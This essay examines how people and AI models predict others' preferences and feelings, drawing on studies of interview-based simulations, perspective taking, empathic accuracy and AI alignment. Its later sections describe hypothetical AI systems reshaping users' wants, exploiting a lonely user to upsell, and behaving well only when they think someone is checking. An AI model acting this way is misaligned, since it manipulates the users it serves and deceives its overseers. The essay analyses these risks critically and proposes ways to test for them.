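The interviews did not improve predictions of how participants played the games, in which they decided, for example, how much money to share. The average error was 0.27 for models given only demographic facts and 0.29 for models also given the interview and survey answers, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own second attempt. The simulated players behaved more like people maximising their earnings than the real players did. These games are artificial, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using what people say to predict what they would do when something is at stake.

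The models that best predicted survey answers also required asking people the most questions. A smaller model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' answers matched 75.2% of people's answers when given their interviews and survey responses, but only 62.2% when given demographic facts about them. This kind of simulation lets researchers reuse a long interview, so it still requires them to conduct one.

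### The teacher's accurate model

A model built from an interview also repeats the interview's mistakes. Suppose the retired teacher needs a hearing aid but tells the interviewer that she manages fine with her hearing, and two weeks later ticks "no difficulty" on a questionnaire. A model that predicts this answer will be scored as accurate, even though the answer is wrong.

The programs trained on phone data had the same weakness. It affects any need that a person leaves out both when she supplies the training material and when researchers check the result. Such a model can fill in an answer she would have given but didn't, but its training doesn't reward it for correcting her. More personal data can make this worse. A crude model that knew only the teacher's age might have predicted that she had trouble hearing, and adding two hours of her reassurances could have reversed that prediction.

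A model of a person can sometimes get around concealment, because people hide things from some listeners and not others. A model trained on Sophie Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT would have given very different answers from one trained on her therapy sessions. But training the first model would have required access to conversations she had kept private, and a person who has adapted to a bad situation may give every listener the same answer.

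A long interview can also contain signs of a need that the person denies. The teacher may mention that she has stopped meeting her friends in cafés. A model should give this remark little weight when predicting what she would say about her hearing, but substantial weight when predicting the result of a hearing test.

The argument has less force for S, because substituted judgment is about what she would have chosen, not what she needed. But a choice can depend on a mistaken forecast. The healthy people in the dialysis study expected to be much less happy on dialysis than the patients actually were. A predictor built from surveys of healthy people would predict refusal for patients who might later have been glad of treatment. Doctors may still have to respect a refusal based on such a forecast, but they should not treat the prediction as evidence that the patient's life would have gone badly.

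### Predicting how things turn out

Some models already predict outcomes instead of choices. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024) reviews 68 studies that predicted how patients would rate their pain, movement or quality of life after a medical event, most often joint surgery. The median AUC for the best models was 0.77 (guessing gives 0.5). Only one study tested its model on outside data.

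From these models, a patient can learn something she could not otherwise have known before treatment. She may dread a knee replacement, but people like her may report much less pain a year later. The prediction can correct what she expects from the surgery, but not a habit of playing down her pain, because the outcome is also measured by questionnaire. The most useful predictors, too, were patients' own reports from before the treatment.

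The review goes too far in suggesting that if a model could predict how a patient would rate her life after a treatment, doctors would know whether she would prefer to have it. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion even if he is certain that it would restore him to a life he enjoys.

To avoid relying on self-reports at all, a model needs a criterion that doesn't depend on them. The Vanderbilt program had such a criterion because researchers checked it against recorded suicide attempts. Its predictions were useful where staff did not routinely ask about suicide. The argument about the teacher's model therefore concerns how people train and score models and does not limit every model.

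But someone still has to choose which outcome the model should optimize. A model designed only to maximize survival would recommend that doctors continue S's tube feeding indefinitely, whatever she would have thought of it.

### Why a choice does not reveal a value

AI researchers face a similar problem when they try to build systems that act according to people's values. They often design these systems to satisfy people's preferences, which they infer from choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach preferentist and criticises four assumptions behind it: that people act, at least roughly, to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that one serving many should satisfy their combined preferences.

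In a common formula for inferring preferences, the probability that a person makes a choice *c* is proportional to exp(β × *U*(*c*)), where *U*(*c*) is how much she values what she expects from it and β is how reliably she picks what she values more. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and when it is very large she almost always picks the option she values most. If she values the first of two options by *d* more than the second, she picks the first with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β*d*)).

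Suppose the teacher turns up the television instead of ringing the hearing clinic on nine evenings out of ten. The formula then gives β*d* = ln 9, or about 2.2. If β is 1, *d* is 2.2 and she values the louder television more. But if β is −1, *d* is −2.2, so ringing the clinic would be better by her own standards and she usually picks the worse option. Her behaviour fits both explanations equally well. Tan and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that preferring simpler explanations does not solve this problem.

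The teacher quite likely wants to hear her friends but is mistaken about what would help. To find this out, a system would have to know her reasons. Tan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that researchers should model these too. They add that some values may have no common measure. The teacher may not be able to say how many evenings with friends would make up for wearing a device she finds embarrassing, but researchers who use a single utility score assume that there is an answer.

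Tan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on the standards. A good assistant might answer the teacher's question about loud televisions and also mention a hearing test. The proposal is a programme for research, and it leaves much of the meaning of "good" undefined.

### When the system helps to form the preference

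Inferring preferences is harder still if the system is changing them. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that a person has several layers of preference, from momentary wants to lasting values, and that these form and change over time, partly through interaction with technology. A system can then satisfy someone by changing what she wants to match what it provides, and her satisfaction at the end doesn't show whether it did this or met the preferences she already had. If a companion chatbot gradually makes the teacher content to spend every evening talking to it, she may rate it highly, but it will have created a new adaptive preference in her.

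A small experiment shows how easily preferences can change while a system is learning them. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained a prototype AI agent to make medical decisions for them in case they lost capacity. Over five rounds of scenarios, nine of them revised at least one preference they had entered. One participant said the scenarios revealed small differences between cases that could change a choice, which sounds like learning. Some participants also changed a setting to steer the agent. The number of revisions alone can't show whether people were learning, steering the agent, or being manipulated by it.

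Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose limits on how. For example, a system should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper commitments, and she should still endorse the outcome when she looks back on it. The second limit is weak because the system will have partly shaped the person looking back, and if it has changed her wants thoroughly, she will endorse the change. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and false beliefs, and those limits would have to provide most of the protection in such a case.

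A stricter rule would allow only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran point out that this rule always allows doing nothing and may forbid almost anything useful.

### Who decides instead?

The obvious objection to both papers is that if a user's preferences don't determine what counts as good for her, the designer probably will. A dishonest company could claim that its users need more time with its product. Even an honest one could mistake its engineers' idea of a good life for everyone's, as many people do when they judge disabled people's lives.

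Tan and colleagues recognize the problem and propose negotiation among everyone affected. That is better than leaving it to the company, but some people may not ask for what they have given up on, just as deprived people may not when they help choose which capabilities count. Kanwal and Tran's approach also leaves a lot to designers, who have to decide how much conflict or regret to permit and how the system presents people's options.

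Keeping preferences as the target does not remove the designer's influence. Kanwal and Tran describe work by Micah Carroll and colleagues showing that different methods favour preferences from different moments. A recommender system that aims for immediate engagement serves what users want now, while one trained on their ratings serves the preferences they have afterwards. By choosing a method, the designer chooses which of these preferences to serve, perhaps without noticing.

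Preferences still give the user a way to object. If the teacher says she doesn't want a hearing test, there may be good reason to think she is wrong, and a system may tell her why, but it should not book the appointment. Her refusal should limit what the system does even if it isn't an accurate guide to what she needs.

A patient preference predictor could give people the same chance to object if they used it before falling ill. Earp and colleagues describe a suggestion by Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style that the model draft an advance directive, which the person then corrects while she still can. S could have crossed out a wrong prediction about tube feeding and told her husband and parents why. As with other suggestions from a model, it would be safer to ask the person for her own answer before showing her the model's, and to ask again a year later.

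## Experiments on imagining another person's point of view

S's husband could not ask her about tube feeding, so he had to imagine what she would have said. People also imagine the views of wives, patients and customers they could ask. Psychologists call this perspective taking and sometimes contrast it with perspective getting, which means learning another person's view from that person, usually by asking.

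Most people expect perspective taking to work. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reported a survey of 336 people, each of whom read about one of eight tests of how well people understand others. About 68% predicted that people who put themselves in the other person's shoes would do better than people given no special instructions. Another 16% expected them to do worse, and 16% expected no difference.

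### Faces, lies and partners' tastes

In the first 15 experiments, participants named the emotion in photographs of faces or postures, looked at a picture of only someone's eyes and chose a word for what the person was thinking, or judged whether a smile was genuine or an answer was true. Some were told to imagine being the person in the picture or video. They reported trying harder to do this than the other participants did, and they took longer, but on average they were slightly less accurate. In the first experiment, for example, they got 17.9 of 24 faces right, while the others got 19.1.

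These experiments do not show that perspective taking is harmful. Most of the differences, taken individually, were small enough to be due to chance. In the test with smiles, imagining the other person's point of view significantly lowered accuracy in one experiment but significantly raised it when the researchers repeated the test.

Photographs of strangers may also be an unfair test, because participants knew nothing about the people in them. In the next nine experiments, the participants were couples, or strangers who had just met and talked. Most of them predicted each other's opinions or taste in activities, films, jokes, videos or art. Imagining the other person's point of view did not help here either, even for couples who had spent years together. It made the average error slightly larger on one measure of accuracy and left it about the same on two others.

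Across all 25 experiments, perspective taking lowered accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.13 to 0.32). The effect is small, but Eyal and colleagues had expected an improvement and kept looking for a situation that would produce one.

### Why being less self-centred is not the same as being right

Perspective taking did make people less self-centred in one of the tests. In the test's scenario, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out, and her sister moves it to a red one. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. Those who imagined being Vicki were less likely to be misled by their own knowledge that the violin was in the red container.

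In the puzzle, self-centredness is the only likely source of error, so reducing it improves the answer. With real people, one's own opinion is often good evidence about someone else's. Couples, for example, tend to agree about a lot, and Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which married people would have predicted their partners' answers better by giving their own.

Suppose a daughter has to guess her mother's answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and they agree on seven of them. If she gives her own answers, she gets seven right. If she tries to be less self-centred and changes four of those answers at random, on average 2.8 right answers become wrong and 1.2 wrong answers become right, so her score falls to 5.4. If she and her mother agreed on only three questions, the same approach would raise her average score from 3 to 4.6, even though she understands her mother no better. To show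 insight, she would have to change the answers on which they differ and keep the rest.

Researchers can make perspective taking look more useful than it is by studying only topics on which people are known to disagree, such as what a buyer and a seller each consider a fair price. In several experiments, Eyal and colleagues told some participants to assume that the other person thought exactly as they did. This made the participants' predictions much more self-centred but not significantly less accurate.

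### The couples who asked

The last experiment compared imagining with asking. The researchers recruited 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would rate 20 statements, such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits", on a seven-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree.

The researchers randomly assigned the predictors to five groups. One group used whatever strategy they liked. Another spent five minutes writing about a typical day in their partner's life, as if they were that person. The other three groups spent five minutes asking their partners about all the statements, only the odd-numbered ones, or only the even-numbered ones. The partners described their opinions without using the scale, so the predictors still had to turn what they heard into a number. The two members of each pair then went to separate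 places to complete the questionnaire.

| What the predictor did first | Average error, in points | Correlation with partner's answers | Exactly right, out of 20 | Own estimate of number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 1.46 | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 0.65 and 0.66 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
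| Asked about every statement | 0.88 | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking about every statement reduced the average error by 40%. People who asked about only half the statements improved only on those, so the conversation did not give them a better general understanding of their partners, though the questionnaire's designers had chosen statements that were largely unrelated to one another. People who imagined their partner's day got only slightly more answers exactly right than the three or so expected from random guessing.

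The participants hardly noticed how much asking had helped. Everyone greatly overestimated their accuracy, and people who had heard all the answers were not much more confident than people who had heard none.

The experiment put perspective taking at an unnecessary disadvantage. Imagining someone's commute and lunch has little to do with whether she would like to spend a year in Paris, and participants were instructed to keep to their strategy even if they thought another would be better. But in the earlier experiments with couples, people were asked to imagine their partner's reaction to each item, and that did not reliably help either.

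Asking had a large advantage because people could ask about the same statements that were on the test. Epley, in *Be Mindwise*, compares this to getting the answers from the teacher just before an exam, but points out that life has no rule against it. The conversation may also have influenced the answers. Partners who had discussed every statement gave more similar opinions than those who had discussed none. Someone who has just said aloud that she is old-fashioned may be more likely to tick the same answer five minutes later.

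Asking can also reveal things the questioner would not have imagined. Epley retells a story from an American officer in Afghanistan, whose unit gave villagers a phone number to call when they saw Taliban fighters. Few people called, and the officers assumed that the villagers did not know the number or did not want to inform. When the officers finally asked, the villagers could easily explain that the Taliban shut down the phone towers before coming into town.

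### When the other person's answer is a poor guide

One of the statements the couples discussed was "Our family is too heavily in debt today". A husband who asks his wife about this will learn whether she thinks they owe too much. To find out whether they do, he should look at the bank statements. But he would have counted as accurate if he correctly predicted her answer, even if she was wrong, and the same was true of the model of the retired teacher.

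This scoring was reasonable because the researchers wanted to know how well people understood their partners' opinions. It also means the result favours asking in cases where people can answer well. Eyal and colleagues accept that people may not tell the truth or know their own minds.

The experiments do not show that imagining works any better in those cases. The lie-detection test comes closest, because half of the answers were false. Participants who put themselves in the speaker's place judged 4.8 of the ten answers correctly, compared with 4.9 for the others and five expected by chance. The lies were about things like happy childhood memories, so the speakers had little to lose. A person who is hiding suicidal thoughts has much more reason to be convincing.

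Sharing someone's situation may help more than imagining it. Eyal and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guessed someone's emotional reactions to a series of pictures. They were much more accurate when they saw the pictures themselves than when they watched the person's face, and they greatly overestimated how well they could read faces. Software engineers who knead dough for an afternoon learn something in a similar way. But people can react differently to the same situation, and a brief imitation can be misleading. A sighted person who walks around a room blindfolded learns what it is like to lose her sight suddenly, but not what it is like to have been blind all her life.

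### People who show little

Imagining someone's feelings when instructed to is different from having a tendency to share them. People who are easily moved by others' emotions (affective empathy) might also be good at working out what others feel (cognitive empathy), but researchers had not consistently found this connection in earlier studies.

Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2008), in *It Takes Two*, suspected that how accurately people judge someone's feelings depends on the person being observed. They filmed people talking about the best and worst events in their lives that they were comfortable describing. The speakers then watched their recordings and used a sliding scale to rate how good or bad they had felt at each moment. Thirty-three other people each watched 20 of the 40 selected clips and rated how the speaker felt. The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between a viewer's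 ratings and the speaker's own, which averaged 0.47.

Viewers who described themselves as more empathic were no more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.04). Accuracy was more closely related to how expressive the speakers said they were, meaning how easily other people could usually see what they felt (a correlation of 0.21). More empathic viewers did better than others with the most expressive speakers, but not with the least expressive ones.

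This suggests that empathy helps least with the people who most need someone to notice their distress. Viewers could still read the less expressive speakers to some extent, with an average correlation of 0.34 for the least expressive quarter. But every speaker had agreed to talk about an emotional event on camera, and none was trying to hide anything. A patient who denies suicidal thoughts gives a doctor less evidence of their feelings than any of these speakers gave viewers.

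When a person doesn't say what she feels, the missing words may be the most important loss for anyone trying to judge her feelings. *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy* (Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner, 2009) describes an experiment in which viewers had the picture, the sound or both, and what speakers said was especially important for judging their feelings. A perceptive friend might notice a flat voice or an odd pause, but would mostly lack the evidence that usually makes people accurate.

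Later studies support the 2008 finding about speakers' expressiveness better than the one about viewers' empathy. aan het Rot and Hogenelst (2014), in *The Influence of Affective Empathy and Autism Spectrum Traits on Empathic Accuracy*, used new recordings and 100 viewers. Expressive speakers were again much easier to read, but being empathic did not help viewers significantly more with them than with less expressive speakers. Women's average score on the empathy questionnaire was more than twice men's (48 against 21), yet both groups' ratings had the same average correlation with the speakers' own, 0.57. Empathy still had some bearing on accuracy, since people with more autistic traits did worse at the task, particularly if their affective empathy was low. *Empathic accuracy in individuals at ultra-high risk for psychosis* also found a strong effect of the speaker's expressiveness, but no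 correlation between questionnaire measures of empathy and accuracy remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

The speakers' own ratings may also have been inaccurate, since, as aan het Rot and Hogenelst point out, inexpressive people often have trouble describing their feelings. If a man was sadder than he realised and a viewer noticed, the viewer would be marked wrong. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis using the average of all the viewers' ratings instead of the speaker's. This avoids relying on one person's poor self-knowledge, but a viewer who noticed something that everyone else missed would still be marked wrong.

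### Empathy as a reason to ask

Defenders of empathy can accept all these results and argue that its main value is in making people pay attention to each other. In every experiment, even the participants with no special instructions had to predict what someone else thought or felt, so the task had already directed their attention to that person. At home, no such task prompts a husband to think about how his wife is, and he may go for months without doing so. If he cares about her, he is more likely to wonder, ask and listen to a long answer.

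People need some encouragement to ask. In *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting*, Damen, Pollmann and Grassow had 46 people predict how happy someone else would be with various ways of dividing money. A chat window with that person filled half the screen, and participants knew they could use it at any time, but only 26% asked about the other person's feelings. Asking did not improve these predictions, perhaps because most people can guess how someone feels about getting the smaller share. Asking did help in two further studies, one about product prices and one about attitudes. Most people in these studies asked something, but only 23% in the first and 12.5% in the second asked thoroughly.

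Confidence seems to be part of the problem, since Damen and colleagues found that it made people less likely to ask. Telling people that asking was the best strategy did not make them do it more. Epley gives a similar example from an American military survey of junior officers leaving the service. Three quarters said nobody had asked them why before, apparently because their superiors thought they knew.

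It is less clear that imagining someone's feelings makes people want to ask. Eyal and colleagues say that perspective taking makes people feel closer to others and more willing to cooperate. But when researchers combined the results of many experiments, instructions to imagine another person's feelings did not significantly increase concern compared with no instructions, while instructions to stay objective reduced it. People may already feel about as much concern as imagining can produce. If so, an organisation would do better to stop telling its staff to be detached than to run workshops on perspective taking.

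Imagining other people's views can even make someone behave worse. Epley describes a negotiation in which groups of four people represented fishing fleets that would all lose if they caught too many cod. Those who first considered what each of the others would think was fair became more distrustful and planned to take more fish. They were too cynical about the others, and thinking carefully about the others' views made that cynicism affect them more.

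Empathy may also help by making people willing to talk. Sabato, Gozlan and Eyal (2025), in *Adolescents’ Preferred and Inferred Strategies for Being Accurately Understood by Their Parents*, questioned 150 pairs of Israeli teenagers and parents about times when the teenager was upset. Among the teenagers, 43% most wanted their parent to see things from their point of view, and 24% to be asked how they felt. Parents most often said they relied on asking (39%), and only 12% chose trying to see things from the teenager's point of view.

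The study did not measure accuracy, so what the teenagers wanted may not have helped their parents understand them. Teenagers who thought their parents asked about their feelings also tended to feel better understood and closer to their parents. These are only correlations, and a teenager who gets on well with her mother may welcome her questions more. Still, a parent who asks "how do you feel?" without seeming to have thought about the answer may get a shrug. Saying "I'd have been furious if my friends had done that, but maybe you weren't" shows some effort to understand and makes it easy for the teenager to disagree.

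### Empathy in the clinic

Doctors are a good test of this argument because asking is part of their job. Damen and colleagues cite studies in which doctors interrupted patients after an average of 23 seconds, did not check whether patients had more questions, and failed to respond to patients' hints about their feelings or social lives. More concern for the patient might help a doctor wait for the full answer, but so might a longer appointment, since even a kind doctor may interrupt when 40 people are waiting.

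Clinical research supports empathy less firmly than its popularity suggests. Jodi Halpern, who writes about empathy in medicine at the University of California, Berkeley, says that studies have used the word in many different ways. Most of them also asked doctors to rate their own empathy. This is a poor measure of whether they were empathic with a particular patient, because a doctor who misses a patient's distress has no reason to lower his rating.

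Measures of accuracy avoid this weakness. *The Association Between Emotional Expressions and Empathic Accuracy* cites evidence that therapy goes worse when empathic accuracy is poor. Understanding may help patients recover, but recovering patients may also be more open and therefore easier to understand. The listener's behaviour matters too, because people react to each other's feelings with expressions of their own. In one set of face-to-face conversations, more expressive listeners judged their partners' emotions more accurately, while the partners' expressiveness made no clear difference. The opposite was true for people watching recordings, possibly because a speaker can respond to a listener's face but not to a viewer's.

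The patients who had hidden their suicidal thoughts also believed that a caring response would have helped. A trial could test this by training some doctors to respond this way and checking whether their patients were more likely than other doctors' patients to disclose something they had already reported on an anonymous questionnaire. Asking the doctors whether they felt more empathic afterwards would add very little.

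### Emotion tests, warm words and accuracy in AI systems

Developers who report that a model is "empathic" may mean that it does well on emotion tests, writes warmly, or understands its users correctly. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others, because a chatbot can do the first two and still be wrong about the person using it.

Emotion tests usually have an answer key. In the smile test that Eyal and colleagues used, even the "genuine" smiles came from people trained to move the right facial muscles, so a perfect score would show that someone could recognise a type of smile, not that she could tell who was happy. A language model that scores well on a written emotion test has probably learned what people generally feel in a given situation. This knowledge is useful, but it may mislead the model about a user who is relieved by her mother's death or frightened by a promotion.

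Warm wording is even easier to produce. In the tests with simulated users in crisis, some chatbots' replies were supportive but left out essential questions about the danger. The phrase "that sounds really hard" fits almost any problem, so a user can't judge from it how well a chatbot has understood hers.

Accuracy about a particular person has to be tested separately, and the simulations of a thousand Americans come closest to doing that. Their results resemble those of the couples, since interviewing a person improved predictions much more than knowing her age and background did. They also share the couples' limitation, because the researchers checked the model against what people said.

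Researchers could adapt Zaki's method to test how well chatbots read feelings. They could ask users to rate their mood privately after each message, and have the model estimate it from the messages alone. They could also tell some users to hide a bad mood, which would show how much the model's accuracy depends on users expressing their feelings. A text chatbot cannot see a face or hear a voice, but it has the words, which seem to matter most as long as the user is willing to write them.

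### Building in the motive

If empathy is valuable mainly because it makes people notice, ask and keep listening, developers could try to train AI systems to do these things without settling whether the systems feel anything. There is some evidence that part of this is possible, since CLARITI learned to ask useful questions about software because researchers rewarded it for them. But the user had already brought it the task, and researchers had not rewarded it for the different skill of noticing that a user has mentioned not sleeping in three different conversations.

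The method works equally well for bad purposes. A company could reward a chatbot for asking whatever keeps people talking, and its questions might sound just as caring. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People’s Minds and Prosocial Outcomes* similarly argues that knowing what someone in distress is thinking and feeling makes it easier to help her, but does not guarantee that anyone will. Zaki and colleagues mention sociopaths as an example of people who seem to understand others' emotions without sharing them.

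Suppose a companion chatbot correctly infers that a widow is lonely on Sunday evenings. It could suggest that she ring her sister, or it could offer her a more expensive subscription at that moment. Both responses use the same inference, so greater accuracy would make the chatbot more useful to her if it has good aims and more dangerous if it doesn't. This is a strong objection to treating better emotion reading as progress in itself, but a weaker argument against any emotion reading, because a chatbot that never noticed her loneliness wouldn't suggest the call to her sister.

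Testing for concern therefore requires situations in which the user's interests conflict with what the developer rewards. Researchers could simulate users who would be better off ending the conversation, going to bed or talking to someone else, and record how often the chatbot encourages them to do so. They could also vary the cues that suggest whether anyone is checking. If a chatbot behaves well only when it loses nothing by doing so, it has not shown anything like the motive that leads a good friend to ask again after hearing "I'm fine".
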